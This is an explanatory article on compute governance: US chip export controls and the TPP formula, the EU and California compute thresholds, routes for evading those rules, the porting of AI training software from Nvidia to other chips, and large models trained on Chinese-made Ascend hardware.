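# Evading hardware restrictions on AI: substitute chips and the record of export controls

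## What do hardware restrictions on AI cover, and in what ways can they fail?

Hardware restrictions on artificial intelligence limit who may buy, own or use the chips on which developers train and run AI models, or impose duties based on how much computation a model uses. The United States has had the most extensive restrictions since October 2022, aimed mainly at China. The European Union and California regulate models above a certain total of computation, and some researchers have proposed treaties under which countries would declare their large computing facilities. Steering AI development through such rules is commonly called compute governance. "Compute" means computing power, either the chips available or the total number of operations used for a task.

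These measures work only as long as developers cannot do the same work on hardware, or in places, that the rules do not cover. How long that lasts depends partly on chips and the software that runs on them. There is also a long historical record to learn from, because Western governments spent four decades trying to keep advanced computers out of the Soviet bloc.

### Chips, clusters and the case for controlling them

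A current AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Training it consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, comparing the output with the right answer, and slightly adjusting the weights. Ordinary processors do this slowly, whereas an accelerator, or AI chip, is built for large matrix multiplications. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point, and Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend are rivals. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory beside the chip's logic, supplies data fast enough to keep the logic busy.

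The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. No training run reaches that speed, because chips lose time waiting for data and for each other. The share of peak speed a run achieves is its utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run job. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 800 years for 10^25 FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Ten thousand H100s would need 29 days. Most of the work usually goes into pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words or word pieces.

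The ten thousand chips also have to work together. In a common arrangement, each chip or group of chips processes its own slice of the data, and then all of them combine their corrections to the weights before starting the next step, so slow links delay the whole cluster. A developer therefore needs thousands of accelerators, fast connections between them, and usually a building with as much power as a small town.

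Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the first full statement of why hardware is the natural place to intervene. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are information that anyone can copy at almost no cost, without taking anything from those who already have it. Large clusters are also hard to hide, and officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, a handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the supply of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon.

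The last of these properties, the concentration of the industry, is the weak one. Chips will remain physical and countable, but the concentration seen in the 2020s may not last, because restricted countries have every reason to change it. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the window in which concentrated manufacturing makes such governance possible is already narrowing. Sastry and colleagues' own list of risks includes diversion, evasion and "decoupling", as well as better algorithms and narrow but dangerous models that need little compute. Rules on big clusters don't cover those small models, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone anyway.

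### Three kinds of rule

Switching chips has quite different effects on export controls, computation thresholds and the proposed treaties, though people often discuss these "compute restrictions" as one thing.

Export controls require a seller to get a licence before shipping chips above a certain level of performance to certain countries or customers. They mostly apply regardless of what the buyer trains with the chips, although some also depend on the end use. The controls no longer limit a buyer who can get equally good chips from a seller they don't bind.

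Computation thresholds apply to the model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP presumptively has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of frontier developers, uses a line ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Neither law cares about the brand of chip. A developer who moves a training run from Nvidia hardware to Huawei hardware performs roughly the same number of operations and crosses the line at roughly the same point. If the new chips are slower, the run takes longer and the count stays where it was. (Better algorithms do erode such thresholds, but that is a separate problem from a change of hardware.)

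Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for computation, and that none of them has an independent technical means of verifying those figures. A 2023 US executive order went further by requiring reports on clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An inspector who doubted a developer's figure would presumably look at chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use, and hardware from an unfamiliar supplier could leave fewer such records. Switching chips therefore doesn't exempt a developer from a computation threshold, but it might make a false report harder to detect.

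Treaties that would cover all large clusters exist only as proposals. Ansari describes several, including Haydn Belfield's plan for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a "Global Compute Pause Button" by Ramiah and colleagues, which would combine chip registries with hardware caps on the number of FLOP. Sastry and colleagues also explore an international chip registry. Such a treaty would in principle cover every chip, including substitutes, but a registry can list only the chips that its operators know each factory has produced. The caps would require meters inside the chips, and no working prototype exists. Ansari cites one estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough metered chips were in use. Factories outside the treaty would not have to fit the meters.

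### How the US rule measures a chip

The American controls turn on a number called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula, the Bureau being the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

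MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the result is usually the datasheet speed multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

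The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or about 2,370. A seller cannot lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in another number format. The H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP comes out the same, and when a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts. The Bureau ignores the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" matrices, in which many entries are zero.

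| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Relative to the 4,800 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 4.4 times |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 3.3 times |
| Google TPU v5p | 459 | 7,300 | 1.5 times |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,370 | about half |

The formula applies regardless of which company makes the chip, and a note to the rule says it covers graphics processors, tensor processors (Google's type), neural processors and custom-built chips. Switching from Nvidia to AMD or Google therefore does not help a restricted buyer. The US also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia's, which are made in Taiwan. For a Chinese developer, a useful substitute is a chip from a supplier that Washington cannot stop, which in practice means a Chinese design made in a Chinese factory.

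A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It stops sellers from offering many small, efficient chips that together match a forbidden large one. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 fall under the strictest control if their density is 5.92 or more. A lower tier begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. It falls just below both lower-tier thresholds, almost certainly by design.

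Analysts also use TPP to add up the computing power of different kinds of chips. They express the total in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same combined peak speed. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e. Like TPP, the unit doesn't account for memory or the links between chips.

### The US chip rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first controls on 7 October 2022. It restricted advanced chips, the computers that contain them, equipment for making them, and goods bound for supercomputers in China. This version covered a chip only if both its processing and its connections to other chips were fast enough. Nvidia went on selling by offering a chip with slower connections, the H800.

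A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. In effect from 17 November 2023, it replaced the test of connections with the present scheme based on TPP and density. It extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also required a licence for companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centres are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this last requirement on 31 May 2026, apparently because it had not been understood. When companies asked for longer notice of new rules, the Bureau answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

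In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued two more rules in two days. The first, the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have set up a tiered worldwide licensing system and controlled the weights of certain advanced models. The second, the due-diligence rule that contains the TPP text above, was mainly meant to stop contract manufacturers from unknowingly making restricted chips for Chinese designers. A manufacturer must now presume that any advanced logic chip is restricted. It can overcome the presumption with either an attestation from an approved or authorised designer, or a count showing that the packaged chip has fewer than about 30 billion transistors. (An H100 has 80 billion.) The count is useful because the manufacturer can work it out from the silicon without relying on the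 customer's word.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its connections to other chips. By adding these criteria, the administration tacitly admitted that limiting TPP alone had let useful chips through. By that summer, however, it had changed its mind and promised to grant the licences. In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, describes a long period afterwards in which companies could not be sure which parts of that rule still held.

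The Bureau of Industry and Security then loosened the controls substantively. On 15 January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The named examples are Nvidia's H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory, and AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of 20,900 is just under the limit. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen remote users. The presumption of denial still applies to faster chips, and to chips of this class that reach China from a third country.

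The newest rule, on rented computing, took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, which would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and extends the licence requirement for chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies there. The stated reason for the extension is diversion. Finally, the rule narrows the ways a manufacturer can overcome the presumption about advanced chips.

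As of early December 2026, the law is tighter on rental and on third countries than it has ever been, but looser on direct sales to China than it was in 2023. Direct sales have stopped anyway. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason. Beijing had been restricting imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, and some 600,000 of the chips were reportedly held up in Hong Kong without Chinese approval. Congress may add further restrictions. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes bills that would require location tracking on advanced chips.

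### Five ways around a restriction

The most obvious way to evade a hardware restriction is to do the restricted work on a substitute chip that the restriction does not cover. How likely this is to work depends on what trade lawyers call foreign availability, the ability of a restricted buyer to get a comparable product from a supplier outside the controls. Substitution threatens export controls far more than it threatens a law like the EU's, for the reason given above.

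A buyer can also stay within the law by using weaker chips that are permitted. Manufacturers have a strong commercial motive to build chips that fall just below any threshold, which is how the H800 and the H20 came about. Whether many weaker chips can replace fewer good ones depends on memory, electricity and the connections between chips as much as on arithmetic speed.

Scattered chips are a problem mainly for rules that apply to large clusters. If a developer can train one model across many separate sites, each site may be too small to require registration or reporting. The American rental rule addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities that share work over a network as one system. A treaty registry would need a similar provision and a way to detect the links.

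Diversion is the movement of restricted goods to a forbidden user or country after an apparently lawful sale, and a diverted chip works as well for its new user as for the original buyer. Ansari observes that export controls rely on an ability to verify who is using a chip after its sale and to detect transfers through third countries, but do not provide that ability.

With remote access, a user in one country rents time on hardware in another, and the chip never moves. Until last month this was largely lawful for Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export rules. The Bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014.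 The position made sense when the worry was that a foreign buyer might take a machine apart or use it in a weapons laboratory, but it makes much less sense when the concern is the results of the computation, which the user receives over the network. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the aim is to bring the rules on remote use into line with those on physical shipment.

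All five happen to some degree, or plausibly could, but that alone is little evidence of whether a restriction works. Evasion is leakage if too little restricted computing power gets through to do what the restriction was meant to prevent, and defeat if enough does. Suppose a forbidden buyer obtains 5,000 H100s and runs them as one cluster at 40% utilisation. The cluster would complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days, but a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 16 years. This single consignment would defeat a treaty whose members have agreed that nobody will train above 10^25 FLOP. Under an export control meant to keep one country's developers from matching the largest models elsewhere, it would be leakage, and probably tolerable.

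Whether a control has failed therefore depends on its purpose, and the American purpose has not been very clear. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. Morrison Foerster describes a wider effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies need for frontier models, including civilian ones. A weapons laboratory may need far less computing power than a company at the frontier, so a leak too small to defeat the wider effort could still defeat the narrower one. Delay and expense also matter. A substitute that arrives three years late at twice the price has got around the control, but the control has still succeeded if the government only wanted a three-year delay.

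## Can AI training software be moved from one kind of chip to another?

A substitute chip helps a restricted developer only if training software runs well on it, and most of that software was developed on Nvidia's hardware. Several large companies outside China have moved their training software to other chips, so it can be done. It is harder to establish how much of a new chip's speed the moved software can use, and how much labour the move takes. Both depend on the lower layers of the software, which most AI researchers never work on.

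### One training step, from Python to the chip

Researchers training a language model might write it in Python with PyTorch, which Meta started, or JAX, which comes from Google. Their code describes each training step as a list of mathematical operations. Hardly anything in the list refers to a particular chip, so this layer of the software can move to another kind of chip almost unchanged.

A compiler then turns the list into programs for the chip. It merges neighbouring operations so that the chip doesn't have to write every intermediate result to memory and read it back. This cuts memory traffic by a factor of two to five, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a joint account by Meta and AMD of moving training work from Nvidia's chips to AMD's. The early stages of compiling are common to all chips, but each chip needs its own final stage.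 Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes how the same code in Triton, a language for programming AI chips, passes through shared stages and comes out as separate machine programs for Nvidia's chips, AMD's chips and Meta's own MTIA.

Those programs are called kernels, and each performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The programmer has to decide how to cut the matrices into tiles that fit the chip's small, fast memory, when to fetch the next tile, and how to share the work among the arithmetic units. The best choices differ between chips. Nvidia's chips run threads of work in groups of 32 and AMD's in groups of 64, so a kernel that assumes 32 will probably run on an AMD chip, but slowly. *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that on Huawei's Ascend chips the programmer writes two programs for each operation, one to divide up the data and another to schedule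 the computation. Kernels therefore need rewriting, or at least retuning, after almost any move to a different kind of chip.

The last piece is the communication library, which combines the corrections from all the chips before the next step begins. AMD's version offers the same functions as Nvidia's, called NCCL, but Zhang and colleagues found it half as fast at first. This was partly because its message format wrote 128 bytes at a time, while AMD's chips handle memory in 64-byte lines. A new 64-byte format doubled the speed of two common operations, and with other changes the library came within 10–15% of NCCL.

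| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Huawei Ascend | After a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch | Nearly all of it carries over |
| Compiler | Inductor, Triton | Inductor, Triton | Part of CANN, Huawei's software platform | The final stages are new |
| Kernel language | CUDA | HIP | AscendC | Kernels need translating or rewriting, then tuning |
| Communication library | NCCL | RCCL | HCCL | The chip's maker supplies a new one |

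### How CUDA ties developers to Nvidia

CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, consists of a version of C++ for writing kernels, a compiler, and a large collection of libraries for matrix multiplication, neural networks and other tasks. Nvidia supports it only on its own chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), an article from the company that hosts most openly released models, traces the reliance on CUDA to 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet famously won a competition using Nvidia hardware. Developers then built PyTorch and the other common tools around CUDA, and a generation of programmers learnt it.

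Nvidia's customers also help improve its software by using it. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, leading developers push the chips to their limits and expose bottlenecks, which Nvidia then fixes in its libraries or its next chip. A rival with few such customers finds fewer of the faults in its own products.

Software probably ties developers to Nvidia less tightly than is commonly thought, though. Kernels written for one Nvidia generation often need major changes for the next. The H100's generation, for instance, introduced a new unit for moving data and a new way of grouping threads, and *KernelEvolve* puts the interval between such changes at 12 to 18 months. A developer who stays with Nvidia therefore has to port kernels regularly anyway, so changing supplier adds less work than a full port.

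Developers are also moving to more portable languages for their own convenience. Meta now has over 8,000 kernels in Triton, more than it has in CUDA. Hugging Face notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote kernels for its V3.2 model in TileLang, a language meant to work across several makers' chips.

### Training without Nvidia outside China

Google has trained its large language models on TPUs for years. Its 2022 paper on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters (weights), reported a run on 6,144 TPUs at 46% utilisation, which was high for the time. But Google itself designs the chip, the compiler and JAX, so it had little CUDA code to move.

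Anthropic is better evidence of portability, because it uses Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips for its Claude models. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million TPUs, and Amazon said the Trainium cluster Anthropic was using had nearly 500,000 chips. Anthropic has said little about how much engineering it takes to use all three kinds of chip.

The public record for language models on AMD chips is much smaller. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes pre-training a model called ZAYA1-base on 12 trillion tokens (words or word pieces) with AMD's MI300X chips and AMD networking, and calls the hardware ready for frontier-scale training. The later *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) treats the hardware as proven only for a model of 8 billion parameters and leaves much larger models to future work. ZAYA1 is a mixture-of-experts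 model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token, so only about 0.7 billion parameters are active at a time. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, its pre-training took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or one two-hundredth of the EU's threshold.

Intel's training runs on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, used more hardware but a similarly small amount of computation. Aurora has 127,488 GPU "tiles", each half of an Intel GPU. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens, using 3,072 tiles. It averaged 67.0 on nine standard tests, against 68.5 for OLMoE, a model of the same design that the Allen Institute for AI trained on somewhat more data. The similar scores are decent evidence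 that Intel's software computes correctly.

The team then trained models of 20, 100 and 220 billion parameters on the same number of tiles, but stopped each after 100 billion tokens because the aim was only to show that the software could handle models of these sizes. The largest has 10 billion active parameters, so its training took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of what the 7-billion-parameter model used.

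Vooturi and colleagues also ran the largest model on more and more tiles, from 384 up to 12,288. Scaling efficiency settled at around 90%, meaning that each tile did about 90% as much work per second as in the smallest run. This is a good result for the communication software, but it doesn't measure utilisation, because a program that uses only half of each chip's capacity can still scale well.

The strongest evidence that frontier models can be trained without Nvidia chips comes from Google and Anthropic, which have published little about what it takes to switch chips. The detailed accounts of switching come from much smaller training runs or from other kinds of model.

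### What a port costs

Meta's move to AMD is the best-documented port. The company uses tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X chips to train recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. A tool first translated the CUDA code into HIP, AMD's counterpart, and most of it then ran with little manual effort. But on one model that ranks posts, the translated code ran at only two-thirds of the speed that Zhang and colleagues eventually reached by rewriting kernels and using the AMD chip's larger memory to process more examples at once. Some kernels needed a different algorithm, because operations in which thousands of threads update the same number could run over ten times slower than on Nvidia's B200.

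After this work, the MI350X averaged 101% of the B200's throughput across ten models, ranging from 82% to 130%. This result may not hold for language models. Matrix multiplication, which dominates language-model training, took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the AMD chip, partly because of a number format that newer models use less. The jobs in the comparison ran on 8 to 128 chips, whereas training a frontier language model takes thousands working in sync. Meta also ran its B200s at 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000, which favored AMD. Meta has also trained language models on clusters of more than 2,000 MI350Xs but has not yet published the results.

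Zhang and colleagues give no total for the labour, though their paper has 58 authors. *KernelEvolve* puts the time an expert needs to write and tune one kernel for one new platform at two to eight weeks. Meta has thousands of kernel variants, so doing them all by hand would take decades of combined expert time.

Another problem is that chips occasionally return a wrong number without crashing, and in a large cluster this happens often enough to matter. Meta's engineers built checks that repeat a training step and compare the results, then use a majority vote among the chips in one machine to find the faulty one. These checks caught more than twice as many errors as AMD's own tool. Across tens of models that Meta trained on both brands, the final training loss (the measure of prediction error) agreed to within 0.3%. On Aurora, some machines kept running while producing meaningless values,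 so Vooturi and colleagues' software checks every chip and restarts the job with spare machines.

Mistakes in the software can be even subtler. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) describes a small project that an AI agent moved from an Nvidia GPU to four TPU chips. The converted code ran to the end without an error message, but the model's accuracy fell from 86.53% to 84.89%. Training code often caps the size of each correction to the model's weights, and here a library had applied the cap on each chip before averaging the corrections instead of afterwards. In a pre-training run lasting months, a fault like this could waste a lot of computing before anyone traced it.

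A port that works but runs less efficiently needs more chips. The number follows from a simple formula:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilisation × time)

At 40% utilisation, as before, 10,000 H100s finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. At 30%, finishing in the same time takes about 13,300 H100s (10,000 × 40/30), which is a third more chips and roughly a third more electricity. If the substitute chip also has half the H100's peak speed, the number needed doubles to about 26,700. A developer who can't get more chips can instead run the original 10,000 H100s for 39 days, so a moderate loss of utilisation causes a delay but wouldn't usually stop a project.

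### AI systems that write the kernels

Until recently, either an expert wrote a fast kernel or a compiler found one by searching through many possible arrangements of the same operation, as the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes. AI agents have added a third way. An agent writes a kernel, compiles it, compares its output with that of a trusted version, measures its speed and tries again.

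Meta's KernelEvolve system uses an AI agent to write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out AI operations on a chip, for Nvidia and AMD chips and for Meta's own MTIA. In a paper revised in July 2026, Meta describes testing it on 160 PyTorch operations on three platforms. All 480 kernels gave correct results, and development time fell from weeks to hours. The MTIA result is the most informative because that chip's documentation is private and no language model had learnt to program it. Meta supplied the missing knowledge in a database that the agent consults.

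The AMD port used the same system, and its agents succeeded more than 80% of the time on dozens of production kernels, according to Zhang and colleagues. In one case, an agent rewrote an attention kernel (the part of a model that relates each item in a sequence to the others) that had run half as fast on AMD as on Nvidia. The new version was 15–20% faster than Nvidia's and increased the whole model's training speed by 25%.

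Huawei's chips started from a much worse position. *AscendCraft* (2026) points out that public Ascend code is scarce and that programmers have to control memory and timing explicitly. In tests published in 2025 and early 2026, language models given one attempt to write an Ascend kernel passed at most 2.1% of the time, compared with 44–53% for CUDA. The large amount of public CUDA code thus gave Nvidia a second advantage, because AI systems had learnt to write for its chips too.

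Feedback and written expertise have since closed much of that gap. Huawei's CAKE system, which Pan and colleagues presented in October 2026, combines existing language models with a library of Ascend knowledge and repeated testing on real chips. Its kernels covered 53 operations and passed 98.28% of 4,240 hidden test cases, though the pass rate fell to about 95% on the eight hardest operations. On average, they ran 1.334 times as fast as PyTorch's standard software on Ascend.

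Huawei also wrote the test, which *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The test awards each operation 20 points for compiling, 30 for correct results and up to 50 for speed, where matching the existing software earns 25 and reaching the chip's theoretical limit earns 50. Correct kernels that only matched the existing software's speed would therefore score 75. CAKE scored 78.63, counting its best result for each operation across several rounds. Its speed gains are modest, and many kernels remain far slower than the hardware allows. After 20 rounds of improvement and 1,037 calls to a language model, one showcase kernel still took on average 12.6 times the theoretical minimum time.

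All of these results concern single kernels, apart from the gain in Meta's recommendation model. Sun and colleagues tested small but complete training runs. They chose ten PyTorch research projects whose experiments fit on a single 16-gigabyte chip and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, move them from Nvidia GPUs to Google TPUs. Eight met their goal, which was either to reproduce the original paper's main finding or to match the GPU result. The agent's language-model use cost $2 to $23 per project, and people had to step in 2.4 times per project on average.

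Of the 70 attempts, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. The most common cause was wasted time, for instance when the compiler kept recompiling the same program. A completed training run on TPUs cost between 0.47 and 3.6 times as much as on the GPU.

AI agents have therefore greatly reduced the work of writing kernels, the most laborious part of a port. They haven't yet shown that they can move a large pre-training run and keep it correct across thousands of chips. At that scale, much of the effort goes into I/O, communication and silent errors. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for one model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Coding agents have improved so fast that a government would be unwise to count on this difficulty lasting more than a year or two.

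### Portable software and the supply of chips

CUDA is a commercial advantage for Nvidia and was never part of the export controls, but it incidentally reinforced them by making alternatives to Nvidia's chips less attractive. That effect is now weakening. Meta and AMD have released their improvements as open-source software, which anyone can use.

However, most of the successful ports are to chips from other American companies, and the same controls limit a restricted developer's access to those. The MI350X, for example, has a TPP of at least 36,800, more than seven times the main threshold. Developers using Chinese chips are limited much more by the supply of chips than by the difficulty of porting code. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If better software raised utilisation from 30% to 40%, each Huawei chip would deliver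 a third more computing power, but Nvidia's output would still be about 19 times as large.

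## Have large models been trained on Chinese-made chips?

Yes, large models have been trained on Chinese-made chips, using up to about 10^25 FLOP. Huawei reported a pre-training run of that size on its own Ascend chips in April 2025, and the food-delivery company Meituan reported another, on Chinese-made chips, in June 2026. Both companies have an interest in making these claims, but their accounts are detailed enough for outsiders to check against each other. Between the two announcements, DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, reportedly tried to train a model on Ascend chips and gave up.

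### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei's Pangu Team (2025), in *Pangu Ultra*, described a model with 135 billion parameters, which the team pre-trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. It is a dense model, meaning that it uses all of its parameters for every token. The usual rule of thumb gives the size of the run:

6 × 135 billion parameters × 13.2 trillion tokens ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just above the EU's threshold. The team reported utilisation of over 50%, which would be good on Nvidia hardware too.

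Huawei's engineers had to solve two problems to train the model. The first was that models this deep, with 94 layers, are prone to sudden jumps in prediction error that can do permanent damage. The engineers prevented these jumps by starting from smaller weights and changing how each layer scales its output. The second was that chips sat idle for much of the time. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each group of chips holds a few layers and passes its results to the next group. Later groups wait for the first results to reach them, and earlier groups wait at the end while the later ones finish. The engineers cut this waiting from 30.45% of the time to 6.8% by dividing the layers more finely.

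A month later, Huawei's Pangu Team published *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, of which about 39 billion are active for any token. These models are harder to train because each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts, which puts much more strain on the links between chips. The first version of the software reached 18.9% utilisation on about 4,000 Ascend chips. After many improvements, the team reached 30.0% on about 6,000.

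The engineers also designed the model around the chip. They built a simulator of the Ascend 910B, an older chip in the range, and used it to compare about 10,000 possible designs. Ascend chips are fast at arithmetic relative to their memory and network speed, so wide layers, which do more arithmetic for each number fetched, did better in the simulation. The engineers made the matrix dimensions multiples of 256, because the chip's matrix unit works on blocks of 16 by 16 and would otherwise waste part of each block. In the simulation, a version with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66.

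Most leading models are now mixtures of experts, so 30% is probably a better guide than 50% to what Ascend chips can deliver. Huawei's own engineers, with full knowledge of the hardware, achieved that 30%.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt in 2025

An outside customer's training run is a better test of whether a chip is ready for general use than the chip maker's own. DeepSeek's run on Huawei's Ascend chips failed, despite Huawei's help, in the same year that Huawei's own run succeeded. Press reports at the time identified the model as R2, the planned successor to DeepSeek's R1, and said that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's for inference (running a finished model to answer users). Since DeepSeek's engineers are among the best in China at getting the most out of hardware, the most likely explanation is that a large Ascend run in 2025 still depended on knowledge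 that Huawei had not managed to pass on.

In January 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released an image generator called GLM-Image and said it had trained the model entirely on Ascend hardware. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, a hundredth as many as the model Meituan released that summer, and training a model that small avoids most of the problems of coordinating thousands of chips.

### What Meituan disclosed about LongCat-2.0

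Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 30 June 2026. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) describes it as equal in size to DeepSeek's flagship. According to Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, pre-training used more than 35 trillion tokens and took "millions of accelerator-days" (an earlier version said "accelerator-hours"). Meituan trained the model and deployed it at scale on what it calls AI ASIC superpods. An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work. Meituan said in a Chinese-language statement that it used 50,000 domestic chips, but did not name their maker, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

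The maker is almost certainly Huawei. Meituan's engineers worked on faults in HCCL, Huawei's communication library, according to a report on the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026, *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*). It is less clear which Huawei chip they used.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) give the fullest outside analysis in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. They start with Meituan's remark that its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. The Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes and the newer 950 series has at least 112, so they conclude that Meituan used the 910B, which has 64, or a similar chip. In *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, xyzlabs reports that others think it was the 910C. A 910C consists of two pieces of silicon with 64 gigabytes each, so Meituan's remark would also fit that chip if the company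 counted each piece separately.

The cluster's layout is slight evidence that the chips were 910Cs. Meituan's superpods contain up to 48 machines, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 910Cs, with eight in each of 48 machines. The dispute over which chip Meituan used makes little difference to the estimate of the run's length, because half a 910C is about as fast as a 910B, so 50,000 910C halves would have roughly the same total speed as 50,000 910Bs. If Meituan had 50,000 complete 910Cs, it had about twice as much hardware as the analysts assume and used it about half as efficiently.

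| Figure | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | Meituan |
| Active parameters per token | 48 billion on average, from 33 to 56 billion | Meituan |
| Training data | More than 35 trillion tokens | Meituan |
| Number of chips | 50,000 | Meituan |
| Steady throughput | More than 1 trillion tokens a day | Meituan |
| Type of chip | Ascend 910B or similar | Inferred by Tech Buzz China and Cunningham from the memory remark |
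| Total computation | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Calculated by Tech Buzz China and Cunningham |
| Utilisation | 30% | Borrowed by them from Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE |
| Share of time spent making progress | 40–75% | Assumed by them |
| Length of the run | About 33 days | Calculated by them |

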